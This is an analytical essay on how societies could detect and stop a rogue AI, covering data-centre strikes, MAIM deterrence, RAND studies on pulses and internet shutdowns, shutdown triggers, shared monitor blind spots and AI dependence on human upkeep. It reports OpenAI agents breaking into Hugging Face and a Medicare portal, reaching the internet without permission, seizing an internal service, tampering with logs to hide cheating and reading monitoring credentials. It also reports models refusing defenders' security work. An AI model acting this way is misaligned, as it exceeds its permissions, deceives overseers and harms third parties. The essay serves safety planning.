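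On 15 September, 198 days after the first strike, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in the UAE zone that burned on 1 March. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and on the region's shared equipment. It promised more news on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* notes that the company gave no date for reopening either region.

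Haranas reports that by then most customers had already resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. The wider company seems to have suffered little. AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a record pace of about $169 billion a year, and Amazon planned to spend $220 billion that year, mostly on new infrastructure. Revenue is only a rough measure of the effect, since the two regions may already have been a small part of the business.

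This record is encouraging for anyone who wants to shut down a particular data centre. Drones and the fires they started put large data centres out of action and did lasting damage, without bombs like those used at Fordow. But the outage has been long partly because of the continuing war. Iran attacked Bahrain repeatedly, and engineers cannot easily rebuild under fire. A single strike in peacetime might have kept the buildings closed for much less time.

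This record is discouraging for anyone who wants to stop a program that can run elsewhere. Most customers survived the loss of the buildings even though they had not designed their systems for a war. They had valid accounts and Amazon's help in moving, both of which a rogue AI might lack. Authorities chasing a rogue AI would presumably try to close its accounts at the same time as they struck the buildings. But an AI that already had copies running in other countries would not need to move.

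Owners may now make data centres harder to destroy. Tom's Hardware reports that the UAE is considering putting some underground. A buried data centre would still need large amounts of electricity and cooling, so attackers might be able to disable it from outside, much as Israel apparently did at Natanz. But a country that spreads out and buries its computers to protect them from an enemy will also find them harder to destroy if a rogue AI takes control of them.

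### Deterrence by threatening data centres

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments should use the threat of such damage against one another. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. They call the regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. MAIM concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

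According to the proposal, a government that expects a rival to gain sole control of a superintelligence will fear that the rival could use it to dominate everyone else. This gives the government a reason to sabotage the rival's project, perhaps first with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, by bombing the data centres. If each side knows that the other can and would do this, neither should start a race that it expects to end in sabotage. To keep the threats under control, the proposal recommends that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, make data centres more transparent to rivals, and build them far from cities.

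The idea of threatening data centres predates *Superintelligence Strategy*. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions a 2023 *TIME* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI development and said its signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". By "rogue" he meant one that broke the agreement, not one that an AI had taken over. His airstrike would enforce a treaty, whereas MAIM relies on each government's fear of its rivals.

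MIRI notes that this kind of threat depends on the assumption that outsiders can detect and interrupt AI progress at a level where doing so would prevent smarter-than-human AI. If the warning signs appear too late or a project can recover quickly, the threat loses much of its value.

MAIM can succeed without destroying every copy of a model, so it needs much less from a strike than eradicating a rogue AI would. A delay may be enough. If a project needs T more months at full capacity and a strike permanently removes a fraction f of its computers, the remaining work takes

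T / (1 − f)

months, assuming that progress is proportional to computing power. A project with 12 months to go would need 24 after losing half its computers, and 120 after losing 90%. The strikes on AWS are therefore better evidence for MAIM than for the shutdown assumption. They suggest that attackers can damage large data centres for many months, and a developer in the middle of a race might find that intolerable.

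The threat must also outweigh the prize. Suppose a government would gain G if its project succeeded and lose L if rivals stopped it, and that q is the chance that they would stop it. Compared with not racing, the project looks like a bad bet only if

q > G / (G + L)

If leaders value superintelligence as much as what they would lose by being stopped, a 50% chance of being stopped is enough to deter them. If they value it ten times as much, the chance has to be above 91%. Deterrence depends on the leaders' own estimate of that chance. A rival could lower the threshold by threatening more damage, but that would make any strike more likely to start a war.

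### Objections to the deterrence proposal

A government that expects sabotage can put data centres underground, store models in several places or divide the work among many sites. One objection is that these preparations are slow and hard to conceal, and that the largest AI projects need too much electricity and too many chips to hide easily. Rivals could also strike before the protection was finished. I think this objection is fairly strong for today's largest projects, though a visible effort to bury data centres could itself provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

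This reply may weaken over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that argues for cooperation instead of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks), predicts that the deterrence will be temporary because chips and algorithms will keep improving. If, for illustration, the number of chips needed for a dangerous project halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,100 in five years. At any similar rate, the number of places that could house such a project would grow quickly. Supporters could answer that a few years of delay would still be valuable if governments used them to reach an agreement.

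Escalation worries critics more. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that a race for superintelligence could cause confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, with much less clarity about the rules. One side might mean a cyberattack on a data centre as a limited warning, while the other sees it as the start of a war. *Against racing to AGI* adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word".

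As a partial reply, the same paper points out that a race without such deterrence also raises the risk of escalation. MAIM should therefore be compared with the race that might otherwise happen, not with a peaceful world. The strikes on AWS are weak evidence of which is more dangerous, because Iran was already at war with the United States when it attacked. Nobody knows how a nuclear-armed government would respond to a strike on its most valuable data centre in peacetime.

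Another dispute is whether governments would see enough danger to make the threat at all. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage, because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the most likely route to dominance is a "recursion", in which AI carries out AI research without human help, and that a lead of a few months could then become very large. It also argues that no promise of peaceful use would reassure a rival such as Russia. These arguments help explain why a government would want to strike, but if progress becomes that fast, rivals may have only weeks to detect the project and stop it.

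Deterrence might even make the AI itself more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* reports an argument that a long period of MAIM could raise the chance of misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with those of the people who built it. Governments would want systems that strongly favoured their own side and policed its rivals, and systems developed this way might be more inclined to seek power. The argument is plausible but speculative, and it is a weak reason to prefer an open race, which could produce the same pressure.

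*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND study (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), instead recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops, without trying to win the race or restrict it. One of its proposed measures is to make AI infrastructure more resilient. This has an advantage over MAIM, because a government that can survive an attack has less reason to panic and strike first. But MAIM depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable, so a country that followed this advice thoroughly could weaken its rivals' threats.

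MAIM would be of little direct use once an AI had escaped, because a government that had lost control of the AI could not stop it in response to a threat. Strikes would then have to stop the AI by physically destroying the computers it runs on.

### Three ways to attack an AI that has spread worldwide

Vermeer examined this harder problem in the RAND paper that provided the earlier figures on electromagnetic pulses. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. He looked for technical responses that could have global reach and that the United States could carry out quickly on its own, and chose three: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and specialised software that would fight the rogue AI.

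After what he calls an "initial, cursory examination", Vermeer concluded that air strikes on computers and power plants, as well as microwave attacks, would be hard to scale to the whole world, so he left them out. He also left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he thought they would probably be critical parts of a wider response. His paper is therefore evidence about an AI that is already everywhere, and doesn't show that bombing one known data centre would fail.

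#### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion in space can send a damaging pulse over more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse is weak across most of that area. Vermeer estimates that the field exceeds 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. At that rate, he calculates, covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Dividing the country's area of about 8 million square kilometres by 100,000 gives 80.

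He also considers covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, which would take about 150 detonations. This figure ignores overlap between the affected areas, so covering continuous territory without gaps would take more. The explosions would also have to be spaced out in time, because the atmosphere needs an unknown period to recover before another pulse can work properly. An AI or its helpers might use that time to respond.

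Attackers would need far fewer weapons if they had a list of targets, such as all the data centres in one country. But a list also makes gentler methods possible. Vermeer points out that authorities could cut the power to a group of data centres or a whole region without setting off a nuclear weapon.

Even with enough warheads, shielding makes the damage to computers uncertain, and the pulse might harm the electricity network more than the computers. Losing the network could still stop an AI that needed it, but would also cut off hospitals, water pumps and the people trying to respond. Vermeer therefore adds the condition that the pulse must harm the AI more than it harms humanity's ability to fight back. If the AI could restore itself from a backup or had shielded robots, the attack might leave people worse off.

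Other nuclear powers would also have to refrain from retaliating, even though dozens of American warheads exploding in space would look to them exactly like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer concludes that these conditions are extremely unlikely to all be met at once.

#### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to keep a rogue AI from copying itself further and to stop its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers shutting down the internet by interfering with the system that directs traffic between networks, disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and exchange points.

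The internet has no central switch for traffic between networks. If all the largest network operators stopped announcing their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable, but many of those operators are outside the United States. Monitoring systems would detect the disruption and might reverse it automatically.

The domain name system looks more manageable because 12 organisations run its 13 main servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the servers' information, so Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day. He also doubts that losing names would hinder a capable AI much, because software needs website names less than people do.

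Disconnecting the hardware would be more thorough, but there is too much of it. Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling a few of the busiest could disrupt most traffic, but satellites, connections within countries and the private networks of large companies would still carry some of the rest. He judges that a complete physical disconnection could not be done quickly enough to help.

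Shutting down the internet would at best contain the AI. Every copy could keep running wherever it was, and people would have to find those copies without using the internet. The shutdown would also immediately disrupt payments, public safety services and much of industry, which depend on the network. A short, partial shutdown might still be worthwhile if it slowed the AI while people worked to remove it by other means.

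#### Software that fights the AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI tools against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for its copies and remove them. Both would have to enter computers without their owners' permission.

He thinks these tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, although nobody has shown that they would. They could reach many computers without destroying them. They could also have a large advantage in processing power, because their operators could run them on whole data centres while the rogue AI might have to steal processing power from scattered devices.

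The main difficulty is controlling the hunters. Strict limits may cause a hunter to lose to an opponent without any, but giving it enough freedom to win could make it a second rogue AI. A built-in kill switch would help, but the rogue AI might find it and switch the hunters off. Testing the hunters beforehand would also be difficult, because a realistic test needs something like the opponent they are supposed to defeat.

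### Using several methods together

Vermeer suggests using the options in layers, since none looks reliable alone. Hunters might attack the AI first, followed by an internet shutdown to limit its spread and, as a last resort, a nuclear pulse. But these methods can interfere with one another. Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the hunters to reach new copies of the AI or receive instructions, and a pulse could destroy the data centres that gave the hunters their advantage.

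Bombing every large data centre would deprive a widely spread AI of its most powerful computers, which could slow it considerably, but it would also remove much of the computing power available to the people fighting it. Whether the strikes would help on balance depends on how much the AI relies on large data centres. Once it can run on many ordinary computers in many countries, it is much harder to stop, and losing the large data centres may hurt its opponents more than the AI.

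Vermeer concludes that governments should above all try to prevent such a crisis, and should plan together before one happens. He limited his study to what the United States could do alone and at short notice, which ruled out some of the more promising responses. If governments had agreed on a plan in advance, each could cut the power or network connections of the sites in its own territory, and no foreign air force would need to reach them.

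## Noticing in time and deciding to strike

A plan that governments agree in advance is no use until somebody notices the danger and decides to act. Noticing and deciding are the first two steps of the takedown chain, and a better weapon cannot make up for a failure in either. Two incidents in 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers, give some idea of how long these steps can take.

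### Two break-ins and their discovery

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI's technical report lists several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and let the tests resume on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

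Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it a day later as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents only on 20 July, when the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they matched. By then someone had already notified the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

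Stopping the agents took even longer. OpenAI began shutting down the hacking tests on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with the main family of models involved. It then found another version from that family and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI owned the models and wanted them off, but it still needed nine days to find every version in use.

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI made the assessment afterwards, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alarm also might not have helped, because the test continued after the alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The new 30-minute limit for dismissing an alarm is probably the more important change, because responders who are still unsure after that must now stop the agents.

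Nobody noticed the other break-in for weeks. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, following a review of billions of past runs. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

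At least 38 of those 92 days therefore passed after OpenAI knew about the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it, according to Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026). OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, so its staff may not have thought the matter urgent. They would presumably have reported a dangerous attack sooner, but they would still have had to detect it first.

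A runaway aircraft is much easier to notice, because its operators usually know within seconds that it has stopped responding. The agents in these incidents were still doing tasks that OpenAI had given them, so there was no obvious malfunction. In some runs they also tried to hide their cheating by tampering with their logs. An AI that put more effort into hiding could presumably go unnoticed for longer.

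### The Robot Insurgency exercise

People who notice an attack may still not know who or what is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND used to test how officials and analysts would handle this. In each run, which lasted about two hours, the participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

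The runs had 50 participants in all: seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix of participants varied greatly between runs. In the third run, 11 of the 12 participants were analysts, while all 11 in the fourth had worked in government.

In the first half, a cyberattack has struck driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, investigators have established that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

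The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help very quickly to lock down networks. These responses were incompatible because a government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time.

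The participants did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of essential services, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

They also disagreed about the public's role. Some suggested that civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, as a form of civil defence. Others objected that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Neither of the two groups that discussed this reached agreement.

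All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. They mostly lacked information and ways to act selectively. They did not know which machines were most at risk, which infrastructure to unplug first, or what harm the shutdown itself would cause. Many of the machines would belong to private companies or come from abroad, so the government would need those companies' help. Some participants thought that shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the machines, because an attacker might control the software.

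In the second half, every group wanted to strike back at the AI but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who also co-wrote this study, had examined the drawbacks of those weapons separately. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so far.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask for than of how well they would perform. RAND wrote uncertainty about the attacker into the scenario, so it is unsurprising that participants found it important. RAND also told them the attacker's identity after a week. OpenAI took a similar time, nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in, to discover that its own agents were involved, but it took much longer to discover the Medicare break-in.

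### Who may bring down a drone

Someone defending a building against a drone can often act without knowing who sent it, which helps because the police often can't find out. Internet Policy Review's *Europe wants the sky full of drones* reports that Norwegian police could not identify the operator in most of 490 drone sightings reported in one year. But in peacetime, few people have the legal right to bring a drone down.

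US law prohibits destroying aircraft in flight, and the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) explains that state and local agencies needed an exemption before they could use counter-drone technology. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026), the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Energy already had authority to respond but did not have enough equipment and staff. By 20 June 2026, officials had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around the football World Cup's US venues.

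Congress created the exemption in December 2025 with the SAFER SKIES Act, and detailed rules took effect on 1 July 2026. Police and prison officers may now disable or seize a drone that poses a credible threat, but only after training in person at an FBI centre. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that officers with only the basic online certificate may not do so even in an emergency. An agency must notify the FBI 30 days before an operation, submit a plan seven days before, and tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching the equipment on. Anyone who knowingly fails to give these notices risks a fine of up to $100,000. The rules suit a planned event, such as a football match, much better than an unexpected runaway machine. According to the FCC, the US communications regulator, the authority ends on 31 December 2031 unless Congress extends it.

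Each European country sets its own rules for stopping dangerous drones. The police are mainly responsible, and the armed forces help in special situations, according to *Regulatory Frameworks in Support of Counter-UAS*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited research centre. Private citizens may use force only in self-defence, when they cannot avert an unlawful attack any other way.

The German army could previously intervene only against drones over military sites, according to Militarnyi's *Germany Authorizes Military to Shoot Down Unidentified Drones*. On 26 February 2026, parliament voted to let it jam or shoot down drones elsewhere when civilian authorities ask for help (Reuters, 2026). An earlier bill on police powers, quoted by The Independent, allows technical measures against a drone "if averting the danger by other measures would be futile or significantly impeded". That is close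 to a legal definition of a last resort, but an officer has to judge, while the drone is in the air, whether it applies.

Britain, France, Lithuania and Romania had also recently given their security forces powers to bring down drones. In Austria, the military may act against any unauthorised drone without waiting for a request, according to VOL.AT's *When is the military allowed to shoot down drones?*. Skipping the request saves time but leaves fewer people to catch a mistake.

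The US military made such a mistake near Fort Hancock, Texas, in late February 2026. It used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone without knowing that it belonged to another government agency, Customs and Border Protection. *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection had itself fired an anti-drone laser near El Paso two weeks earlier without coordinating with the Federal Aviation Administration, which then closed the city's airspace for several hours. That shot hit nothing. The authorities said the Fort Hancock incident took place far from populated areas, and the consequences were apparently the loss of one small drone and a new round of flight restrictions.

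### Why people put off the decision

Someone with full legal authority may still hesitate, and often for good reasons. Suppose that pausing a system costs C whether or not the system is dangerous, and prevents a loss of H if it is. If p is the chance that the system is dangerous, a pause is worthwhile on average when

p > C / H

If a pause costs $10 million and could prevent a loss of $1 billion, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. But someone who pauses at 2% will be wrong 49 times out of 50, and each time colleagues will see a loss of $10 million and no disaster. A sensible policy can therefore look like a series of blunders, and the person responsible may lose the job before a pause prevents a disaster.

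The formula also shows why a company may wait longer than the public would like. If the company would bear only a tenth of the $1 billion loss, a pause is worth its cost to the company only when the chance of danger is above 10%. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI would have borne the whole cost of stopping the test in June, while much of the harm fell on another company.

Dependence on a service raises C. After OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and then had to take him back, the essay *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* argued that shutting down a widely used AI would be like switching off the internet. Customers, employees and shareholders would know exactly what they had lost, while the benefit to everyone else would be avoiding a disaster that might never have happened.

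People may also delay because they hope the problem will pass. In 2022, NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have delayed the mission. Managers kept finding reasons for optimism in the forecasts until it was too late to move the rocket. Each short delay can be reasonable, but delays add up, and the problem may grow quickly in the meantime. If a rogue program doubled its number of copies every six hours, a board that spent 24 hours investigating would face 16 times as many copies by the end.

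In a comment under the essay, a reader rejects the comparison with Altman. The reader argues that the board had support at first and lost it only when it could not give a good reason for firing him, so people would back a shutdown if they saw a real reason for it. The objection is fair, and clear evidence would make the decision easier. But the evidence may become clear only after the AI has done serious harm, and the staff who let OpenAI's test continue in June had to judge an ambiguous alarm.

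### Deciding before the emergency

One remedy is to agree before a crisis on what should trigger a shutdown. The essay recommends clear criteria, regular rehearsals, and an independent official with the authority to order the shutdown, like the safety officer who can destroy a stray rocket. The person on duty is then less likely to hesitate, because they only have to recognise that the agreed condition has occurred. They are also protected from blame for a false alarm.

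A trigger has to be something people can recognise, which is harder with AI than with rockets. A safety officer can see a rocket cross a line on a map, but the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over AI should set off an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it. Developers should also set out who alerts whom as a situation gets worse, and practise doing so. Governments should consider making incident reports compulsory, which might have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's record of the Medicare break-in and its email.

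Even good criteria can fail to cover new kinds of behaviour. OpenAI concluded that its agents' behaviour did not always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident, and it is now defining which behaviours staff must escalate and who may order a pause. In early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not realised how significant the agents' messages to one another were, and a trigger based on earlier incidents might have missed them too.

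*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes circuit breakers for accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow. These would stop the activity automatically and be easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading after a sharp fall. If an AI deliberately resists control, the paper proposes that officials start with mild measures and escalate to harsher ones, which would need approval from progressively higher levels of government. Each measure would stay in place until officials had verified that the threat was gone.

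He divides the measures into three classes by severity. The mildest affect at most a single data centre. The next shut down groups of data centres, parts of the network or fleets of robots. The most extreme shut off power and other essential infrastructure, which could harm billions of people, so he reserves them for an imminent threat to humanity's control of its future.

The proposal relies heavily on detection and verification but leaves both mostly to others. Officials have to know whether they face an accident or an opponent before they can choose the right response, and the participants in RAND's exercise could not tell at first. The proposal also calls for very high confidence before the most extreme measures, but acknowledges that people may be unable to get it quickly.

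His case for preparing society to withstand a shutdown is stronger. If hospitals, food suppliers and water companies could manage for a while without the network, shutting it down would do less harm (a lower C in the formula), and officials would be more willing to order it. The participants in RAND's exercise also asked for backup systems for essential services, along with secure communications, a private channel to China and rules for engaging a rogue AI. All of these would also help against an ordinary cyberattack, so governments have reason to pay for them even if they doubt that an AI will ever go rogue.

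### When there is no time to ask

People can take part in a decision only if there is time to notice, decide and act before the machine does its damage. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and then gives them 30 minutes to rule out a real problem, about an hour in total. Bloomberg's sources, cited by Axios, said the agents attacked Hugging Face over a matter of hours, so a pause after one hour might have stopped the attack partway. It would have come too late for an attack that took ten minutes.

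Andrew Rubin, who runs the security company Illumio, told Axios that organisations "no longer have time to detect, investigate, and respond" before an attack does its damage. His company sells defences against such attacks, but OpenAI seems to have reached a similar view. It is developing a way to end tests automatically if staff do not answer an alarm, and its longer-term goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. Ukraine's developers are automating interceptor drones for much the same reason.

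Because an automatic trigger acts so quickly, a false alarm takes effect before anyone can question it. Suppose a trigger checks a system once a minute and goes off by mistake once in a million checks. It makes 525,600 checks a year, so it has about a 41% chance of causing at least one false shutdown in that time. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of one in about 52 million checks. A false shutdown every couple of years would be easily tolerable if it only paused a laboratory experiment, but not if it cut off a country's electricity.

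Gruetzemacher therefore considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the most extreme measures. He allows a possible exception when an AI has already made people unable to respond, and suggests that operators might need standing instructions to shut down if they can't reach anyone in charge. But an ordinary communications failure could look the same to them. He also recommends that a circuit breaker disconnect the system if somebody tampers with the breaker. This prevents an AI from keeping itself running by disabling the breaker, but lets anyone who can damage the breaker cause a shutdown.

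Automatic weapons have the same problem, and it is worse because nobody can undo a shot. Automation might have prevented the mistake at Fort Hancock if the computer had a current list of friendly flights. Without that list, it could have shot down the drone even sooner.

### Safeguards that share an AI model

Faster defences will probably rely on AI to recognise targets, assign interceptors and watch other AI systems. This creates a risk of common-cause failure, which can be serious even when the safeguards share only some weaknesses.

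Suppose that each of several AI monitors misses 10% of dangerous actions. Half of those misses come from a blind spot that all the monitors share, and the rest are independent. The chance that all n monitors miss an action is

P(all miss) = c + (1 − c)rⁿ

where c is the chance that the action falls in the shared blind spot, here 5%, and r is the chance that a single monitor misses an action outside it, here about 5.3%.

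| Number of monitors | All miss, if fully independent | All miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The second monitor helps, but the third adds almost nothing. With the shared blind spot, three monitors miss 50 times as many dangerous actions as three independent ones would.

Hugging Face had a similar problem while it was under attack. According to Fortune (2026), its defenders first tried two of Anthropic's models, Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails. Having two models did not help because both came from the same developer and apparently had similar restrictions. Switching to an openly available model from another developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, solved the problem, but only because the team had that alternative and enough time to change.

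The Hugging Face incident also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the sensors of its cybersecurity monitoring tool. There is no indication that they used these credentials to blind the tool, but the monitoring was not fully separate from the agents it was supposed to watch. OpenAI now says that prevention, detection and response each need several independent controls, and that developers should expect models to attack those controls.

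Physical defences could lose their independence in the same way. Suppose a command system uses an AI model to pick out hostile drones, and each interceptor uses the same model to confirm its target. If the model mistakes a delivery drone for a weapon, the interceptor will probably repeat the mistake, so the confirmation adds very little. If the dangerous machines also run on that model, a flaw in its training could make them misbehave and prevent the defence from recognising it, which would leave the interceptors useless as a last resort.

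Using models from different developers reduces this risk but probably doesn't remove it, because developers train their models on similar data and may run them in the same data centres. Communications are another shared weakness. Participants in one run of RAND's exercise pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network, so the people who authorise a response might be unable to reach those who carry it out.

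A person who identifies the target by eye and can fire without the network is a much more independent check. But people are the slowest part of the defence, and speed is the main reason to automate it. When an attack leaves time for a human decision, keeping people and equipment that can work without the AI is probably worth the delay. Against faster attacks, defenders may have to accept some shared weaknesses to respond at all.

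## Dependence on human upkeep

If the machines cannot run for long without people, defenders who respond too slowly to prevent an attack may still outlast them. Upkeep is everything the machines need from people: energy, spare parts, chips, repair and new production. Unlike a machine hit by a missile, which is disabled at once, a machine that loses its upkeep keeps working until something runs out or breaks.

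### Starving machines instead of shooting them

A defender who withholds upkeep does not have to find and reach each machine. If a company stops selling batteries, this affects robots hidden in sheds as much as those in the street. The method can therefore still work when there are too many machines to shoot. It also stops the owner from replacing losses, and in the earlier factory model, preventing replacement mattered more than destroying a larger share of the machines each time. The defender does not have to distinguish compromised machines from harmless ones, although the harmless ones stop too.

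It is slow, however. Suppose robots break down at random, after m days on average, and nobody repairs them. The share still working after t days is

e^(−t/m)

If robots last a week on average, 1.4% still work after 30 days. If they last a year on average, 92% still work after 30 days and 5% after three years. Machines that could take parts from broken ones would last longer.

Stopping only new production is even slower. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and the number in use rose by 9% to 5 million. The net increase was about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 robots, or 4% of the earlier total, presumably left service. At that rate, a fleet that still received repairs but no replacements would take about 17 years to shrink by half, or somewhat less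 as the remaining robots aged.

The fastest ways to withhold upkeep also do people the most harm. A long blackout would stop most battery-powered robots within days, but it would also stop water pumps, and hospitals once their generators ran out of fuel. Ending chip sales would hurt people much less but would achieve almost nothing in the first few months. A rogue AI running unnoticed in commercial data centres would receive upkeep anyway, because people maintain those buildings for their own reasons.

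### The RAND extinction study

An AI's need for people is central to *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study from May 2025. Its lead author, Vermeer, also examined nuclear pulses and internet shutdowns as responses to a rogue AI. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone and did not consider whether it would try.

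The team considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. They concluded that detonating even all the world's nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. They considered disease a plausible threat, but one that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, many of them in communities that had isolated themselves. Extremely powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but an AI would have to get them manufactured on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it.

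In all three cases, an AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. Upkeep matters because the first attack would probably leave survivors, and the AI would have to pursue them after society had collapsed. By then, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would "almost certainly shut down", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

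This argument applies even to an AI that doesn't care about its own survival, since it would still have to finish killing everyone. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, argues more simply that AIs that killed everyone before they could sustain themselves would be "taking themselves down" too. That gives a well-informed AI a reason to wait, but it doesn't protect against one that misjudges how much it needs people. Vermeer does not treat the four requirements as permanent protection either. He thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that met all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

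The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected to the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It saw no reason for a very capable AI to limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of. It also argued that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. Once an AI had control, the group argued, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else.

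A German army had already invaded the Netherlands, which weakens the Dutch example. A commenter also defended RAND, noting that the team had deliberately chosen a narrow question. But the objection still limits what the study shows about upkeep. An AI must be able to manage without human maintainers to kill the last survivors, but it doesn't need that ability to rule people and keep them working.

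### Robots, factories and chips in 2026

Robots are numerous, but most do one kind of job. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated robot production in 2025 and how quickly it had been growing.

| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Time for annual production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
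| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

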